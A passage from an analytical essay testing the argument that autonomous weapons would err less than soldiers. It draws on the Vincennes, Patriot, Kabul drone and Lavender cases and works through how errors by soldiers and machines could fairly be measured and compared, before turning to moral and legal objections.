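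Armies would also have to say in advance how quickly they intend to approve attacks. If officers judge well in ten minutes but badly in 45 seconds, defenders of the argument can reply that officers won't have ten minutes in a war, but that is true only for targets that must be attacked sooner.

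## Mistaken attacks and AI-assisted targeting in war

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people on board. The ship's computers held accurate data about the approaching aircraft, but several of the crew believed something else. This was roughly the opposite of the error in the overtrust experiments, where people gave up right answers because a machine disagreed with them. Arkin uses the case as his example of scenario fulfilment. It is unusually well documented because the ship recorded its own data, so investigators could compare what the crew said with what their equipment had registered.

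### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and comments from two officers senior to him.

The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. That morning, Iranian gunboats had fired at its helicopter, and the ship was fighting them with its guns when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The plane left 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared, and flew almost straight towards the ship. A missile hit the plane seven minutes and eight seconds after the first radar contact. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire.

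Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Flight 655 sent a code in Mode III, which civil aircraft use but military ones can also send. But about three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification saw a code in Mode II, which is military. Iranian F-14 fighters had used that same code. He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and a crewmate labelled the plane's symbol "F-14" on one of the large screens.

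Fogarty traced this mistake to how the equipment worked. An operator who queried an aircraft had to set the distance from which he wanted an answer. The sailor selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the plane, but the distance setting stayed on the airfield. The military code therefore probably came from an aircraft parked there, and atmospheric conditions that morning could carry such a signal unusually far. Aegis, the ship's combined radar and computer system, matched codes to aircraft automatically and never recorded a military code for Flight 655.

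The Americans radioed nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international frequency, because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. If he did hear a warning to an "unknown aircraft", he might not have realised it was for him.

One officer jumped up and said the plane might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. Rogers had told his superiors he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited when the plane reached that distance, partly because it was emitting no radar signals. At about 15 miles, a petty officer who reported on air contacts began calling out that the plane was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the report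 on without checking the display in front of him. Rogers fired when the plane was about 10 miles away.

The table compares what members of the crew reported or later recalled with what the ship's system recorded around the time of firing.

| | Crew's account | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode II, linked to Iranian F-14s | Mode III only |
| Altitude | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,950 feet and rising |
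| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Route | Off the normal airline path, moving to attack | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre |

Many of Rogers's other reasons for firing were true. The plane had come from an airfield with fighters, was closing fast and had not answered. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and the year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark.

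### Scenario fulfilment and the other explanations

The crew's testimony differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. He drew on their advice and concluded that the petty officer had become convinced the plane was an F-14 and appeared to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought this was the most reasonable explanation, because the petty officer's own display would have shown the plane climbing. The medical team said only that scenario fulfilment "could seem as applying in this case", and Arkin calls it a partial cause.

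Fogarty also gives a simpler explanation for the false altitude. The petty officer may have called out only the plane's distance, which was falling, and others may have mistaken the numbers for altitude. Or he may have read the wrong figure from his display. Either would be an ordinary slip under pressure and wouldn't require him to distort the evidence to fit what he expected. Three others on watch also thought the plane was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that view independently.

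Some of the crew's memories may have formed after the shot. One supervisor remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that the plane passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. Because that number appeared only after the decision to fire, it isn't evidence that scenario fulfilment caused the decision.

The crew may also have been confused because the system changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. When an operator called up 4474 about two minutes before the missile struck, he got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots in the crew's account. Anyone still using the old number would have read accurate data about the wrong plane. Fogarty draws no conclusion from this in his published opinions, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

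The senior officers also disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked in the remaining nine miles. He also thought that without the F-14 label the crew would have treated the plane as an "unidentified assumed hostile" and probably done the same. If Crowe is right, scenario fulfilment happened but did not cause the deaths. But Crowe was not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that he had initially told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor.

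Early press coverage treated the disaster as a human failure. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that the blame had fallen on the sailors who misread the radar data. Crowe likewise wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but the inquiry's recommendations suggest that the design was poorly suited to the job. None of the four large screens for the Vincennes's senior officers could show an aircraft's altitude in real time, so Rogers or his adviser had to look at a small display of numbers to check whether the plane was climbing. Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe asked for more work on the displays so that captains could separate crucial information from the rest.

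The way Rogers had organised his crew also contributed. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, leaving a less experienced man, who had not finished qualifying, in the post that should have checked reports from subordinates. The officer beside Rogers also had to talk on the radio about both the air and the sea battle. The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, describes a 1992 thesis that explains the shooting through such organisational factors, whereas other studies had emphasised combat stress. The two explanations are compatible, since stress may explain why one petty officer was wrong, and the layout and staffing of the control room may explain why nobody corrected him.

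The inquiry doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the crew rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of an airliner. Crowe wrote that the makers of Aegis had never claimed it could identify types of aircraft. The system had the right altitude and code, but it never identified the plane as an airliner.

### Would a machine have held its fire?

Arkin argues that a robot need not be vulnerable to scenario fulfilment, and the tapes give him some support. Software that used the recorded data would have registered that the plane was climbing and had sent only a Mode III code. Shouting in the control room would not have affected it. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone.

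But the data don't determine whether to fire, so somebody would have had to write a rule. Suppose the rule was to fire at any unidentified aircraft that flies straight at the ship, ignores repeated warnings and comes within ten miles. Flight 655 met all those conditions, so a weapon following that rule would have destroyed it without misreading anything. A rule that spared any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved the passengers. But Fogarty found that Iranian military aircraft had used every kind of code and had sometimes followed airline routes, so an attacker could have exploited that rule.

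Heller could reply that people writing the rule on shore would have had weeks to think about this, while Rogers had less than four minutes. They could have programmed the weapon to compare each take-off with the airline timetable and allow for a late departure. That is a real advantage, but they would still have had to decide how much danger to the sailors was acceptable to protect airline passengers. Arkin's robot can wait because nobody is aboard it, but the Vincennes had a crew. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy had stressed to its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

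The people who wrote the rule would also have needed to keep human errors out of the machine. Once a sailor had labelled the plane an F-14, the label was in the ship's system along with the radar data. An autonomous weapon that treated such labels as facts would have repeated his mistake, with no way to detect that he was overexcited.

Some people aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, judged the same aircraft better. Some of the crew took it for a regular flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain judged in the same few minutes that it was no threat. Their task was easier, because the plane was not heading for their ship and they were not in a gun battle. This suggests that the Vincennes crew's mistake had more to do with their circumstances than with any fixed human limit.

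### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system itself had misclassified both aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, it identified one as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

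Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it did that well. The batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight clear successes and one probable success. But the batteries also had to operate among friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days. With 60 Patriot units operating, the board estimated that there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare fault could kill somebody.

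Several of the failures it identified were technical. The coded signal that should have identified friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone", with little outside information to contradict its own picture of the airspace.

The Army's choices about how to use the system also contributed. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which encouraged automation bias. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge had also spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied.

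None of these causes is fear or anger, though some operators may well have been afraid. The operators were too weak a check on a faulty classification, and removing them would not have fixed the fault. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also accepted that an automatic procedure would be needed against heavy missile attacks. Its findings therefore fit the limited conclusion that machines may decide in narrow missions, but they also show how easily an army can use a machine built for a narrow mission in a much wider one.

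The board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong, so it is unclear whether better-trained operators would have caught either mistake in the seconds available.

### Mistakes made from a distance and mistakes made under fire

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military thought the driver, an aid worker, was preparing an attack on the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members three days earlier. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated and blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war.

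Drones had followed the car for about eight hours. The people watching were in no danger from it and had far more time than Rogers. Yet they interpreted ordinary stops and luggage as preparations for an attack, because intelligence had led them to look for a car like this one. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, resembles scenario fulfilment without the immediate danger. The strike therefore extends premise 1 to analysts and officials far from the fighting, although they also felt time pressure because they believed another bombing was imminent.

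The equipment worked, and Said found that the video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss at the time. A better camera, one of the things Arkin expects robots to have, would not have corrected the mistaken belief about the driver. Software that flagged every child in the picture might have stopped the strike, and so might a person assigned to argue against it, which Said recommended for strikes of this kind. Both remedies add a check while leaving the decision with people.

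In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes his own mistake. In August 2009, he led a platoon of Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

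Ramos's account doesn't establish that exhaustion caused his mistake. He says every piece of information he had pointed the same way, so a rested officer might have given the same order. He also thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. To do that, it would have needed information that conflicted with the snipers' reports, such as the positions of his own men. With only those reports and the intercepts, it would probably have supported his conclusion.

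Ramos wants machines to inform such decisions but not make them. He argues that "AI computes; it does not judge", and that close combat requires judgement because soldiers must infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. This argument is the weaker part of his article. His own story is about human judgement failing despite good information, so it can't by itself show that human judgement is indispensable. His claim that software is structurally unable to replace human judgement needs evidence about software, and Heller would answer that a machine could wait to see what the child does.

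Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where he thinks telling targets apart is straightforward. The Vincennes and Patriot shootings cast some doubt on this view, because both happened in the air and one involved an airliner inside its assigned airway. Airspace is easy to interpret when it contains few aircraft and their transponders work, but war can fill it with more aircraft and leave some without working transponders.

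Even so, Ramos would not contradict himself if he accepted that he was wrong and that a machine might have helped him, but still wanted an officer to make the decision.

### What is known about Lavender

People on the Vincennes ignored good data, whereas the Israeli army reportedly relied almost completely on AI targeting software called Lavender in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. The army had reportedly used the software since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, reports that the software was meant to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. According to the investigation, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in those first weeks.

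Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage on how officers approved the names listed by the Lavender software. The army gave them sweeping permission to adopt the lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence or check why the software had chosen someone. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. He and others approved attacks this way although they knew the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

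At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or policeman marked by mistake. It therefore did not test whether a person who examined the evidence properly would have found the errors. If the account is true, an army can keep a person in the procedure while requiring him to do almost nothing.

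Ynet reports that the army's intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results, concluded that the system was 90 per cent accurate and then approved its extensive use. If the same 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. But the reports don't establish how many of those people the army attacked, how large the sample was, or how the checkers decided who belonged to an armed group. Any mistake in the intelligence they used for checking would also affect the measured accuracy. A link to an armed group also doesn't prove that someone was a lawful target.

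The Israeli army disputes the account. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the army as saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reproduces a reply in which the army calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and rejects outright the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

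This dispute is partly about words. Software that cross-references sources can also rank people, and officers can treat a database's output as a list of targets whatever its formal purpose. The dispute about conduct is harder to resolve because the investigation relies on anonymous intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the two newsrooms' reports don't independently confirm each other. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. On the available evidence, it finds that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

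Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examines four digital tools that the Israeli army uses in Gaza and finds that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It concludes that using them risks violating the duty of distinction. Showing that one of these tools caused a particular unlawful death would require the record of that attack.

One Israeli intelligence officer made a version of the fallibility argument when he told reporters that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, he said, and the machine "did it coldly". Software doesn't grieve, but according to the same reporting, commanders decided how little checking to require and accepted as many as 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a suspected junior fighter. Anger after the Hamas attack could have influenced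 both decisions, and the software would then have carried them out.

The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes another reported system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families. If the report is accurate, relatives could die even when Lavender had identified the man correctly, because the army chose to attack people at home.

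### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the most likely place to find evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Russian and Ukrainian troops jam the radio signals that link drones to their pilots, and both are experimenting with fully autonomous drones, such as Russia's V2U, which don't need the link.

Most public evidence about such drones concerns what they can do rather than what they have done in particular attacks. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone carried a camera, a computer and software for recognising vehicles. They usually can't tell from it whether the software chose the final target or a pilot had chosen it before the signal failed, and they can't tell what else was in view. They would need the drone's own record of the attack for that, but a drone that explodes on its target often destroys its record.

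An army that switches to autonomous drones because of jamming does so to hit more targets, not because it has found that the drones obey the law better than pilots do. Wider use would therefore be evidence for premise 3 only if someone investigated the drones' mistakes as thoroughly as Fogarty investigated the Vincennes.

### Why cases don't give error rates

A single well-documented case can refute a sweeping claim. The Patriot shootings show that a person with the power to intervene does not reliably catch a machine's mistake, and the Vincennes case shows that accurate data do not guarantee a correct decision. Cases can also reveal causes that nobody had thought to test, such as the distance setting on the Vincennes.

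A collection of disasters can't show how often people or machines go wrong, because investigators choose cases by their outcome. In the month before the airliner was shot down, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to commercial planes. Nobody held a formal inquiry each time a crew was suspicious and rightly waited. Correct decisions by machines leave even less trace if nobody reviews them.

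Investigators also have stronger reasons to examine some deaths than others. Governments open inquiries when a military mistakenly shoots down a passenger airliner or kills an allied pilot. When a patrol kills a farmer it mistook for a gunman, there may be no investigation, and if the army records him as an enemy fighter, its records will not show the mistake.

Even when the number of mistakes is certain, the error rate depends on what it is divided by. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in 2003 were friendly fire, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets, the other nine being ballistic missiles. Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the same two shootings put the risk to a friendly crew at about one in 20,000 per flight. Comparing either rate with human performance would require a record of what people would have done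 with the same aircraft on the same screens.

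## How to compare the errors of soldiers and machines

Nobody seems to have published the test needed to check the third premise, in which soldiers and machines do the same task in the same conditions and researchers count wrongful deaths in the same way. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller wrote that systematic comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons was "entirely non-existent", although both sides of the debate depend on it.

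Their own figures on human error have the same denominator problem as the Patriot shootings. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed, or 77 per cent. That is a share of losses, not of decisions to fire. If other causes had destroyed 100 American vehicles instead of 8, the share would have been 21 per cent, even if American gunners had made the same number of mistakes. They also write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan, which is again a share of losses.

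### Where the 95 per cent figures come from

Heller's two figures for machines are 94.78 per cent accuracy for photo-sorting software from the Chinese company Malong and nearly 95 per cent certainty for the PatScan weapon scanner. Schwarz and Renic reply that both are company claims from civilian settings. The PatScan figure comes from a promotional video for the scanner, which looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

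They are slightly unfair to Malong, which didn't score itself. It entered a public contest, and the organisers' closing slides, WebVision (2017), give 94.78 as the winning result. Li, Wang and colleagues built the contest from more than 2.4 million web pictures, which they found by searching for 1,000 categories taken from an older contest (*WebVision Challenge*, 2017). People labelled the test pictures.

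But the result in the slides is "top-5 accuracy", which means that the software made five guesses about each picture and scored a success if any of them was right. If it guessed bus, tractor, crane, lorry and tank, it would score a success whether the picture showed a tank or a bus. A weapon has to act on one answer. In slides about their entry, Malong's team, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2017), also reported that several of their networks got between 20 and 26 per cent of the pictures wrong when only the first guess counted. The winning entry may have done somewhat better, but its first guesses were almost certainly right much less than 94.78 per cent of the time.

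The claim that the software matched people is doubtful too. In its press release, Malong Technologies put human performance at 94 to 94.9 per cent "on the same task". The team's later paper, *CurriculumNet* (2018), describes the result only as comparable to human performance on ImageNet, an older image collection, so the human and machine scores seem to come from different photographs.

The PatScan figure is also weak evidence because it measures certainty, a score that software gives its own answer, rather than how often the answer is right. Software can give its answers a certainty of 95 per cent and still be wrong most of the time, especially about objects unlike those in its training pictures. Heller uses the figure to argue that a machine could tell a toy gun from a real one, but software trained to find objects shaped like rifles might well flag both.

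Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts much of this criticism. He agrees that the companies making such predictions have a financial interest in them, and says states must not let corporations decide whether a new weapon is lawful. He says his argument depends only on how a weapon compares with soldiers in a given situation, not on any fixed level of accuracy, and that the state has to prove the weapon is at least as good. He thinks weapons could soon reach that standard in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in cities they may take decades to reach it or never do so.

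This version of the argument is better because it can be tested, and it no longer relies on the two company figures. But to meet Heller's standard, a state must measure its soldiers as carefully as its machines. Three examples with invented numbers show how the measurement could go wrong.

### Twenty fighters in a crowd

Suppose that a group of 1,000 people includes 20 hidden fighters, and that a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians. It flags 19 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians. If a weapon attacked everyone flagged, about seven in ten of its victims would be civilians.

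Suppose a soldier looks at the same crowd. He is more cautious, so he recognises only 14 of the fighters but wrongly suspects only 10 civilians. The table compares both with a broken device that never flags anyone.

| | Fighters flagged (of 20) | Civilians flagged (of 980) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 19 | 49 | 95.0 |
| Soldier | 14 | 10 | 98.4 |
| Broken device | 0 | 0 | 98.0 |

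Overall accuracy is the wrong measure, since the broken device scores higher on it than the classifier. Test results have to include both kinds of error, and then somebody has to decide how to weigh them. The soldier would kill 39 fewer civilians than the classifier but miss five more fighters, who might go on to kill soldiers or civilians.

The legal scholar Marta Bo raises this problem in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller. She notes that states have not agreed on how much error is tolerable. She thinks avoiding attacks on the wrong people is arguably as important as hitting the right ones, because the law balances humanity against military necessity. That seems too generous to the attacker, since the law requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt the person's status. But she is right that developers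 have to train and test their systems to avoid both kinds of error.

The result also depends on what proportion of the crowd are fighters. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same classifier would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so only 5 per cent of the people it flagged would be civilians. An army that tested its machine on an enemy regiment but tested its soldiers in a village could conclude that the machine was far better, even if the two were equally good at recognising fighters.

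### Fewer errors per attack but more attacks

In the second example, soldiers carry out 100 attacks and hit the wrong target in 10 of them, an error rate of 10 per cent. The army then buys autonomous weapons with an error rate of 4 per cent. Because attacks are now cheaper and less dangerous for its own side, it carries out 500 and hits the wrong target in 20. The number of mistakes has doubled even though the error rate has fallen.

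The total number of wrong targets hit falls only if the number of attacks grows by a smaller factor than the old error rate divided by the new one. Here that factor is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5, so the army could go from 100 attacks to 250 without hitting more wrong targets than before.

Growth on this scale is realistic. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States used Maven, its AI targeting software, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

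Maven shows how quickly an army can increase its attacks when finding targets takes less work, although it isn't an autonomous weapon, because people still order the strikes it helps to plan. If the number of attacks rises tenfold, the error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrong targets the same. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no error rate for the strikes.

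More attacks don't always cause more harm, because they might replace artillery fire that would have killed more civilians, or shorten the war. In that case, the fair comparison is between whole campaigns with the same military aim. But autonomous weapons could also affect how many wars there are. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to them is that democratic states may start wars more readily if fewer people, including civilians, die in them, although he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. He defends autonomous weapons on the grounds that they would reduce civilian deaths, so his argument requires the total to fall, not only the rate.

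### Scattered errors and shared faults

In the third example, 100 soldiers each make one decision, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. On average there will be 5 errors. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is

√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2

About 98 per cent of the time, there will be between 1 and 10 errors.

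Now replace the soldiers with 100 copies of a weapon that all run the same software. There is a 5 per cent chance that one shared fault will spoil all 100 decisions, and otherwise every decision is right. The average is again 5 errors, but the standard deviation is

100 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21.8

The weapons make no mistakes nineteen times out of twenty, and 100 mistakes the other time. An army that tried them once would probably see no mistakes and conclude that they were much better than its soldiers, although on average they make as many mistakes as the soldiers do.

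Real errors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For n decisions with error rate p, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, the standard deviation is

√( np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from 2.2 to 7.2 in this example. Soldiers' errors are correlated too, because soldiers share orders, intelligence and rumours. On the USS Vincennes, one wrong report of an F-14 misled several people. But two platoons a hundred miles apart have much less in common than two copies of a program.

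The shared software also has an advantage, because once engineers find a fault they can correct it in every copy, whereas no army can quickly retrain all its soldiers. This helps less the more attacks the weapons carry out before anyone notices the fault.

Shared faults also make tests less informative. If decisions are independent, about 300 in a row without a mistake are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, because a weapon with a 1 per cent error rate would make no mistakes in 300 decisions only about 5 per cent of the time. But correct decisions in the same desert do not give that confidence about how the software will perform in snow, because they are not independent tests of its performance there.

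### The people behind the machine's errors

Removing the soldier doesn't remove human error, because people build the machine and decide how to use it. They choose the training pictures, label them, set how certain the system must be before the weapon may fire, and write the rules on where to send it. Bo gives the example of facial recognition software, which recognises men far more accurately than women and generally does better with lighter skin. Such biases arise when the training data includes too few people of some kinds, or none.

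Targeting software also contains its designers' assumptions about how fighters behave. According to Bo, such software may count regularly changing one's phone number as one of several signs that a person is a combatant. People who have fled their homes may also change phones often. If the designers overlooked them when choosing the signs, the software will repeat that mistake with everyone it assesses.

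Choosing a threshold also moves judgement to other people. In the crowd of 1,000, a stricter threshold might make the classifier flag only 14 fighters and 10 civilians, the same as the soldier. Somebody has to choose between the two settings, and even a rested official in an office may be under pressure to produce more targets.

Kate Conroy, who researches autonomous systems, similarly traced unreliable machines to the people who develop, test, update and deploy them in a Red Cross conference panel (*Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024). She also argued that in some of the most shocking cases of AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars, the software did exactly what people had asked it to do. A test that counted only technical failures would miss these cases.

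Heller answers that soldiers are biased too, and that engineers have already reduced bias in AI systems in several non-military fields. He asks whether it matters to a dead civilian which kind of error killed him. It doesn't, so a count of deaths should treat both kinds alike. But the comparison must then include everyone who trained, informed and commanded the soldier, and everyone who designed, supplied and deployed the machine.

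Bo doubts that anyone can separate soldiers' errors from machines' so neatly, because most armies plan to combine people and machines, and errors by one lead to errors by the other. That makes it hard to decide who is to blame for a particular death, but testers can still count how many people each arrangement wrongly attacks, including those that combine the two.

### What a fair test would need

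Trabucco and Heller propose six research steps for each legal principle. Researchers would first list the mental tasks the principle requires. They would then measure how well machines do those tasks now and forecast how much they will improve, and do the same for soldiers. Finally, they would map the situations in which each is likely to comply better with the principle.

One of their examples is a civilian truck loaded with building supplies and parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, a soldier or a machine has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of success, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting all four right would be only 81 per cent. Good results on object recognition alone would therefore be weak evidence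 that the truck is safe.

In their other example, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. Researchers could stage both scenes and count errors. Proportionality is harder to test because even experts may disagree about whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Researchers could measure how often soldiers and machines agreed with a panel of lawyers and commanders, but disagreeing with the panel wouldn't necessarily be a mistake.

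Bo asks whether any meaningful comparison is possible without statistics on human error. Heller replies that psychological studies of decision-making indicate how likely soldiers are to make mistakes in combat, and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. But the laboratory results don't give error rates for combat, and the shooting statistics don't measure how often soldiers aim at civilians by mistake. Even so, Bo's objection is a reason to collect the missing figures rather than give up on the comparison.

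Kahn and colleagues gave people 7 or 10 seconds to identify partly or fully obscured aircraft, after practice rounds that measured each person's skill. Researchers could use the same method to give soldiers and machines equally difficult pictures. The original experiment can't show whether people or machines are more accurate, because Kahn and colleagues were studying trust and set in advance whether the algorithm's advice would be right or wrong.

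In tests with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the Maven software reportedly identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. It did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. The figures date from early 2024, and CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since its exercises of that period. The analysts were also not under fire, so the result doesn't refute Heller's claim about frightened and exhausted soldiers. It does show that an army can measure the accuracy of both people and machines, and that people may be more accurate.

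Machines don't seem to have an official pass mark either. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break the law, but doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Conroy wants weapons reviews to include tests and scenarios based on the law of war.

Testing conditions could favour either side. Heller points out that no exercise can make soldiers realistically afraid of dying, so they will probably make fewer mistakes in a test than in battle. A test of a machine can be realistic without fear, and a machine can practise far more often, but the test needs an enemy who is trying to deceive the machine. The people playing the enemy should therefore be free to use camouflage, decoys and civilian clothes, and to change their methods once they learn what the machine looks for.

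Researchers should give soldiers and machines the same sensor data and the same time to decide, wherever the mission allows, so that the test doesn't just compare their equipment. The mix of fighters and civilians in the test should resemble that of the planned mission. Researchers should count every civilian wrongly attacked, whether or not the mistake was reasonable, and repeat the test in enough places and weather conditions to expose shared faults. The army should say how many attacks it expects to carry out with the weapon.

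The third premise would hold for a mission if, in such a test, the weapon wrongly attacked fewer civilians than soldiers did without missing many more fighters, and if the army didn't then use it so much more that the total number of civilians wrongly attacked rose. Heller accepts that the evidence could go against him, and says he would then gladly join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Critics who still opposed a weapon that had passed would need an objection that didn't depend on its error rate.

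## Moral and legal objections that do not depend on error rates

Some philosophers and lawyers say an autonomous weapon should not make lethal force decisions even if it has passed a fair test for the mission and using it would lead to fewer wrongful deaths than sending soldiers. They therefore reject the fourth premise of the fallibility argument, which says that the machine should decide in such a case. Most of their objections are deontological, meaning they appeal to duties and rights instead of results, so better software would not resolve them.

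### Deciding afresh each time

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations rapporteur on unlawful killings, held that a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" can't do justice to the gravity of using force, even if it is more accurate than a person. Heller quotes this as the leading example of the view that killing requires moral judgement. On this view, taking a life is so serious that whoever decides to do it must understand what death is, which requires a conscience and a life to lose. Heyns concluded that a human must make a fresh decision each time.

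Heyns had been less firm in a 2013 report, where he wrote that there could be an obligation to use machines if they could comply with the law of war better than people.

Heller accepts that a person has to make the decision, but argues that someone already did by choosing the kinds of people and objects to attack, and that the weapon carries out that choice. The ICRC objects that this choice is too general to count as intending each attack. Someone who fires an ordinary weapon means to hit a particular vehicle at a particular place and time, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows only that it will attack vehicles with a certain signature within a given area and period.

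According to Heller, the same is true of much ordinary fighting. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. During the Cold War, the American CAPTOR mine listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came close enough. Infantry shoot into places where they suspect the enemy is hiding, to make him move or fire back. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet never see the people they kill.

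Schwarz and Renic answer that programming a weapon beforehand is not the same as deciding in the moment to kill someone. They also say the torpedo and the mine are poor comparisons, because the weapons that worry critics will use AI to identify targets by much broader criteria. A soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is there still knows what a person is and what killing one means.

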